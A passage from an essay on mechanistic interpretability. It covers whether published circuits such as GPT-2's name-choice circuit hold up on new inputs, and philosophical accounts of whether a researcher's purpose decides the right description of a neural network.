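They also trained larger networks on functions written in the programming language Java. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to help copy earlier words, left 75% of predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in other languages. There was no such drop on more deeply nested Java code, so success on one kind of new input does not guarantee success on another.

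The contrast with Huang and colleagues may arise partly because they kept what changed the answer when swapped, whereas Friedman and colleagues kept what varied most. Still, the simplified bracket network gave the right answers on familiar inputs, which is the usual evidence that a circuit is faithful.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the best-known circuit on new inputs. According to the published account, GPT-2 small discards the repeated name and outputs the other. That algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, as in a text that introduces Mary and John, adds that Mary was happy, and stops just as John gives someone a drink. But the model still preferred the right name ("Mary" in this example) about 89% of the time. The table shows the average margin in favour of the right name.

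| Sentence | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the giver's name repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Both names occur twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit did better than the full model on sentences that its algorithm should not be able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which removed everything outside the circuit and so cut the paths that carried information about the other name's repetition. The heads that detect repeated names therefore responded only to the giver's name, and the circuit suppressed that name and gave the right answer. When the researchers restored those paths, which took 10 connections for each extra mention of the other name but no heads beyond the original 26, the circuit's margins moved closer to the model's. The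 results on the new sentences are therefore evidence against the simple algorithm, but they support the list of heads.

### Good predictions from false accounts

The published circuit also shows that a false account can give the right answer on new inputs, since it produced the right name for a reason that does not apply to the full model. Li and colleagues found a clearer example in their bracket networks. On familiar sequences, some attention heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on new sequences, which could be taken as evidence that the head helps carry out the rule.

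To test whether these heads helped networks apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly. In networks with one type of these heads, accuracy under the rule fell, as expected. In networks with the other type it rose, so those heads had been lowering accuracy under the rule even though their presence predicted that a network had learned it. They might be side effects of learning the rule, or might malfunction on new inputs. Tests on familiar inputs would not have shown whether the heads helped, because the same ablation lowered accuracy on those inputs by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

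Li and colleagues take this as an argument for judging interpretations by their predictions, even when the causal story is wrong. That is reasonable if the goal is to forecast behaviour, but a good forecast is not enough to show which parts of a network carry out the algorithm. Li and colleagues also had hundreds of networks whose behaviour they could compare, which nobody has for a large language model.

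A true account can also predict badly on new inputs. We could describe perfectly how a one-layer bracket network handles familiar sequences and still miss the first-bracket shortcut, which affects its answers only on new sequences. The description would be true of the inputs it covered, but incomplete.

Success on new inputs cannot distinguish between two algorithms that are both correct. Pair-comparison and first-item, for example, give the same answer to every hierarchical equality puzzle, including puzzles with arrows. A network's mistakes might help distinguish them. If the network confuses two new symbols, pair-comparison predicts that it will misjudge any puzzle that pairs them, whatever the other pair is. First-item computes the answer in one step, so it gives no reason to expect that pattern. Researchers can also repeat interchange interventions on the new inputs, where the two algorithms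 still predict different effects from swaps.

### Who chooses the new inputs

Li and colleagues could distinguish counting from nesting because they chose sequences on which the two rules disagree. The pair (1, 0) exposes the mistake in Jørgensen's puzzle in the same way. But this method works only for rules that somebody has already thought of.

Huang and colleagues chose changes to the input that lowered the model's accuracy without changing how the task should be solved. They used the task's mechanism to define what counts as a new kind of input, partly because the model's training data are often unavailable. This makes sense for predicting errors, but it requires deciding in advance which details are irrelevant. For example, a change of currency is irrelevant to the algorithm for comparing prices, but a model might handle different currencies differently.

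Researchers can also search for the inputs on which an explanation does worst. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, using a million pairs of inputs for each. One input in each pair was the sentence to complete, and the other supplied values for everything outside the circuit. They measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the model's.

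For the name task, the divergence averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved giving a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. A circuit for completing Python documentation also had serious failures. A third circuit, for choosing a later year, was more robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Some of the divergence may come from the test itself, since the two inputs in a pair could differ in much more than the names.

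These were all ordinary inputs for the tasks, and the name task included only eight gifts, so other gifts might reveal more failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hold that a circuit must describe the model's behaviour on all inputs before anyone uses it for guarantees or in safety-critical applications. A researcher who only wants to know how GPT-2 usually chooses a name might reasonably accept a circuit that fails when the gift is a kiss or a necklace.

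## Arguments about purpose: how far the researcher's interests decide the answer

A circuit can be good enough for one researcher and too unreliable for another, so it is tempting to conclude that the right description of a network depends on the researcher's interests. That could mean three different things:

- **Interests choose the question.** One researcher asks why GPT-2 picks the right name, and another asks why it produces a name at all.
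- **Interests choose among true answers.** Descriptions in terms of weights, directions and algorithm steps can all be true of one network, and a researcher uses whichever helps most.
- **Interests make an answer true.** A network runs pair-comparison for a psychologist and first-item for an engineer, and there is no further fact about which one it runs.

Almost everyone accepts that researchers choose questions according to their interests, and few people object if they choose among true answers the same way. The claim that a researcher's interests make an answer true is far more radical, because two researchers could then contradict each other and both be right.

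### Pragmatic accounts of explanation

The best-known pragmatic account of explanation is the one the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave in 1980. He held that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the same sentence can express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, or why he ate the apple and not a pear. The context determines which alternatives matter and what kind of fact is relevant. Similarly, we can ask why the hand-built network for hierarchical equality outputs False for (1, 2, 3, 3). If we mean why it outputs False and not True, the answer is that only one pair matches. If we mean why its final neuron has the value 0.01 and not 0.02, we have to mention the size of the difference and the weight of −0.99. Both answers are true, so the example supports only the claim that the researcher's interests determine which question is being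 asked.

Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski (2010) argue that one explanation can be better than another because it holds under more background conditions, is more precise or more accurate, fits better with other knowledge, or is easier to grasp. These virtues can conflict, so people with different purposes may reasonably prefer different explanations. Angela Potochnik (2017) adds that scientists often make assumptions they know to be false because doing so brings out the causal pattern they care about, though that pattern still has to exist.

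Geiger and colleagues cite these three philosophers when they argue that a good explanation suits the goals, interests and limitations of the people who use it. They treat implementation separately and define it without mentioning users. Researchers' interests could still affect the answer through the class of translations that the definition allows, because Geiger and colleagues expect the right class to vary with the task and the kind of system. Once researchers specify a class, whether it contains a suitable translation is a fact about the network. Williams and colleagues, who call their position explanatory pluralism, would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A division can fail at all three even if researchers hope it will succeed.

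Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible explanations for tiny networks. They suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that predicts behaviour, allows control or helps with decisions. They mention classical mechanics as a precedent, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions. But many rival explanations of a network have only passed the same limited test, and might predict different results for a swap that nobody has tried.

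They also think that clarifying the aims of an explanation resolves the dispute over "interpretability illusions", because researchers can use the directions that Wu and colleagues defended to predict and control the model. This seems only partly right, because the two sides also disagreed about whether a particular MLP in GPT-2 takes part in the task, and clarifying aims can't settle that. Researchers could also use the false carry variable in Llama to control the model, but this didn't show that Llama adds by carrying.

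### Explanations to be found inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a much more realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of computations over the representations it has learned. They call this the ur-explanation and think researchers should try to extract it.

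They define an explanation's success by comparing it with the network layer by layer. Suppose an explanation E implies that the activations at layer i should be sᵢ, while the network's activations are xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to the network, over some range of inputs, to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network.

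One defense of the idea of an ur-explanation adapts the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Its proponents apply the argument twice. First, networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations should under interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

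The argument gives some reason to trust an explanation that succeeds at every layer, but much less reason to believe that no other explanation could do the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example of a faithful explanation is the Clock algorithm, Nanda and colleagues' account of how a network does modular addition. Later work suggests that networks of this kind mostly run a different algorithm, the Pizza, so even an unusually thorough explanation can be wrong about an intermediate step.

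The definition also leaves the level of description open. A complete record of every calculation matches the activations perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a record always exists, and even proves that the network gives a certain output, but is usually too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation. In their view, the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has, and on whether the person wants to make a crude intervention, guarantee performance or satisfy curiosity. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. These realists therefore agree with the pragmatists that people choose among true answers according to their interests.

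### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test of whether a high-level description captures something real. Its main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some groups of cells behave like moving objects. A glider, for instance, has five "on" cells and moves one square diagonally every four steps. Recording a 100 by 100 grid cell by cell takes 10,000 bits at every step. If the grid contains only a glider, about 18 bits can record its position, direction and stage in the cycle, and its later positions follow from these.

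For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data, whether or not anybody has noticed it. He thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same sense. A short description may have exceptions, so two observers can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate. Dennett thinks both can be real and the choice between them is practical.

Critics have replied that data can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, so if any pattern is real, all of them are. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really Real Patterns* describes an attempt by the researcher Millhouse to strengthen the test so that it excludes cases like the dead salmon whose brain scan contained a signal that seemed to track social thinking. Millhouse proposes that a short program should be able to compute the mapping from the physical system to the pattern. This would count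 against the lookup-table map for the toy network, which contains 240 separate answers, and in favour of a rotation of two neurons, which needs a single angle. But researchers would again have to decide how much complexity to allow, because "short" is a matter of degree.

### Choosing the question and finding the variables

Physicists face a similar choice when they describe a gas by its macrostate, such as its temperature and pressure. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore ask whether macrostates are facts about matter or reflections of our ignorance. They can't only reflect ignorance, because an ice cube melts regardless of what anyone knows about it. If they were purely objective, physicists should be forced to use one level of description, but they successfully describe the same fluid both by totals for the whole system and by densities at each point.

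Shalizi and Moore's answer combines the two views in a procedure:

1. Choose some quantities that you can measure and want to predict.
2. Put two histories of measurements in the same class if and only if they give the same probabilities for everything those quantities might do next.
3. If the current measurements do not determine the class, add a variable. If different measurements always lead to the same class, merge them.

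For example, we can't predict the next position of an object moving at a constant velocity from its current position alone, so we have to add its velocity to the description. But in some liquid crystals, the two ends of each rod-shaped molecule are interchangeable, so we can leave out which end points up.

The resulting classes are the coarsest ones that predict the chosen quantities as well as the full history does. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, which discusses Dennett's patterns, mentions this technique and notes that nobody had yet proved its result unique. Shalizi and Moore could later cite such a proof. They write that "Nature has no preferred questions," so the researcher has to choose which quantities to predict, but the system's behaviour then determines the classes.

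A coarse description can be better than a detailed one by an objective measure, the share of its information that helps predict what it describes. Specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, and 87% of that information helps predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the state of every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of that information helps predict the molecules' state a nanosecond later.

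We can apply the procedure to a neural network by treating its later layers as the future. The table shows the result for the first layer of the hand-built network, with small whole numbers as inputs. As before, a and b are the sizes of the differences in the left and right pairs, and y is the final neuron.

| What the researcher wants to predict | What the description of the first layer has to include |
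|---|---|
| The answer, if nobody intervenes | Whether the answer will be True |
| The answer after a swap of either pair's activations | Whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches |
| The exact value of y after such a swap | The differences a and b |

The researcher chooses a row, and the weights determine what goes in the second column. However, the guarantee of uniqueness depends on merging two states only if their predictions are identical. A researcher who also merges states with nearly identical predictions has to decide how large a difference to allow.

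### One network, three purposes

The hand-built network outputs False whenever the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other, so large numbers can make it fail. On the input (1, 2, 1, 301), neither pair matches, so the right answer is True. But the differences are a = 1 and b = 300, so y = 299 − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01, and the network outputs False. Three people might study this network for different purposes.

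An engineer who wants to fix the error needs the weights. Changing the two weights of −0.99 in the last layer to −0.999 makes the answer True and raises the limit from 199 to 1,999. A description in terms of matching pairs doesn't show which numbers to change.

A user who wants to predict when the network will fail needs only the two differences and the limit of 199. The network will be wrong if both pairs differ and one difference is over the limit. This information is also in the weights, but someone would have to work it out. The pair-comparison algorithm can't predict these failures because it always gives the right answer.

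A psychologist who wants to compare the network with a child needs a description that could be true of both. The child has no weight of −0.99, and two faces do not differ by 300, but a child could judge each pair and then compare the judgments, so pair-comparison is the natural level. If the psychologist also asks whether the child and the network make similar mistakes, the sizes of the differences matter again. The child might overlook a slight difference between two greys when the other pair is black and white.

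The best level depends on the researcher's purpose, but some claims about the network are true or false whatever the purpose. All three people have to distinguish the left pair from the right pair, and none of them can correctly say that the first layer stores the first item. The inputs (1, 2, 3, 3) and (4, 5, 3, 3) produce the same first-layer activations (0, 1, 0 and 0). If we changed the first item to 2 in both, the first-item algorithm would answer True for (2, 2, 3, 3) and False for (2, 5, 3, 3). A swap in the first layer cannot produce both answers from identical activations, whatever alignment map we use. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that different inputs always produce different activations.

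### Simple algorithms with exceptions

We now have two candidate descriptions of the network's behaviour. Pair-comparison is simple and familiar but sometimes wrong about the output. The ratio rule, "answer False if one difference is more than 199 times the other", is always right. It also covers cases where only one pair matches, because any positive difference is more than 199 times zero. For whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, the table compares these two descriptions with a third, in which the output is always True.

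| Description | Agreement on random inputs | Agreement with equal numbers of each kind of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 100% | 100% |
| Pair-comparison | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Always True | 99.3% | 49.9% |

The four kinds of puzzle in the last column are those where both pairs match, only the left matches, only the right matches, and neither matches. In nearly all random puzzles neither pair matches, so "always True" looks almost as good as pair-comparison when tested on random inputs. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi's addition to the maxim matters, since a level of precision means little until somebody has chosen how to measure it.

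Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure the trade-off by adding the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does. They let the user set a limit on the error, then look for the simplest explanation within that limit rather than the one with the smallest total. If we apply this only to the network's answers and allow an error of 1%, the simplest explanation is "always True" on random inputs and pair-comparison on the balanced set. If we allow no error, only the ratio rule is left. Gauderis and colleagues also apply the limit to each part of the network that an explanation covers, which makes it harder for an empty description to pass.

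Whether the simple algorithm explains better depends largely on whether its exceptions follow a pattern. Pair-comparison is wrong about nearly five billion of the inputs in this range, and the ratio rule covers all of them in one sentence, so the exact description is clearly better for prediction. If the network instead failed on five unrelated puzzles, the exact description would be pair-comparison plus a list of five exceptions. That list would help somebody repair those five answers, but it wouldn't help anyone predict a sixth failure or understand the successes.

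The choice also affects what we can call a mistake. The output for (1, 2, 1, 301) is wrong for the task, but every step inside the network was correct by the ratio rule. Geiger and colleagues add that, on many accounts, a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. So if we always preferred the algorithm with the errors built in, we could not say that the network's intermediate states represent anything.

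If we take pair-comparison as the standard, facts about the network determine where the mistake is. The left pair (1, 2) produces the same activations whether the right pair is (1, 301) or (1, 6), and the network answers the second puzzle correctly. So the first layer has not misrepresented the left pair as a match, and the mistake is in the later layers, which combine the two differences.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer a simple algorithm to a more accurate one. Simple algorithms may be better for prediction in general, or the larger system may tend to correct the wrong answers. For example, if we trained the hand-built network further on large numbers, training should push it towards pair-comparison, and the limit of 199 would soon no longer apply. The ratio rule is the better predictor for the current network, however.

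### Purposes in current practice

Some researchers now choose their projects mainly by purpose. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. In an introduction to an interview with Nanda, the broadcaster Robert Wiblin wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The DeepMind team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a larger goal. Nanda advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail. In his view, they can still explore out of curiosity if they limit the time and check the results on a proxy task.

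One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the concern that if researchers judge interpretability against methods that take less effort and never look inside a model, only work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

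The new policy is about which questions deserve effort, so it doesn't imply that an account of a network is true because it is useful. The risk is that people will treat success on a proxy task, such as steering a model reliably, as evidence that an account is true.

Chalmers's proposal to describe AI systems by their attitudes to propositions also starts from a purpose. We explain one another mainly by beliefs and desires, and people overseeing an AI system will often want to know what it takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve. They can't learn this from a list of attention heads. Chalmers therefore challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would record all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place this work outside mechanistic interpretability because it does not trace causes step by step, but they think it could be useful in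 practice and contribute to mechanistic research. Such descriptions can also be false. For example, if a thermostat aims at 70 degrees, changing its reading from 60 to 80 should make it turn the heating off. If it doesn't, we have misdescribed its goal or its reading.

Hu and colleagues treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and give the researcher's interests a limited role in choosing it. Researchers first say precisely what they want to explain, which narrows the choice of unit. They then look at neighbouring levels for evidence that the unit is sufficient. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones, so a description of the selective neurons alone would have missed part of the organisation.

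Hu and colleagues also want researchers to revisit the choice of unit later and ask what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. In another study, the individual features that sparse autoencoders learned varied between runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Because they are more stable, the algorithm and the subspaces are better candidates for the mechanism than the components and the individual features.

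However, researchers cannot choose a description by stability alone, because vaguer descriptions tend to be more stable. "It solves hierarchical equality" is true of every successful network, whether it runs pair-comparison or first-item. A researcher who wants to know how a network solves the puzzle needs the most stable description that still distinguishes pair-comparison from first-item.
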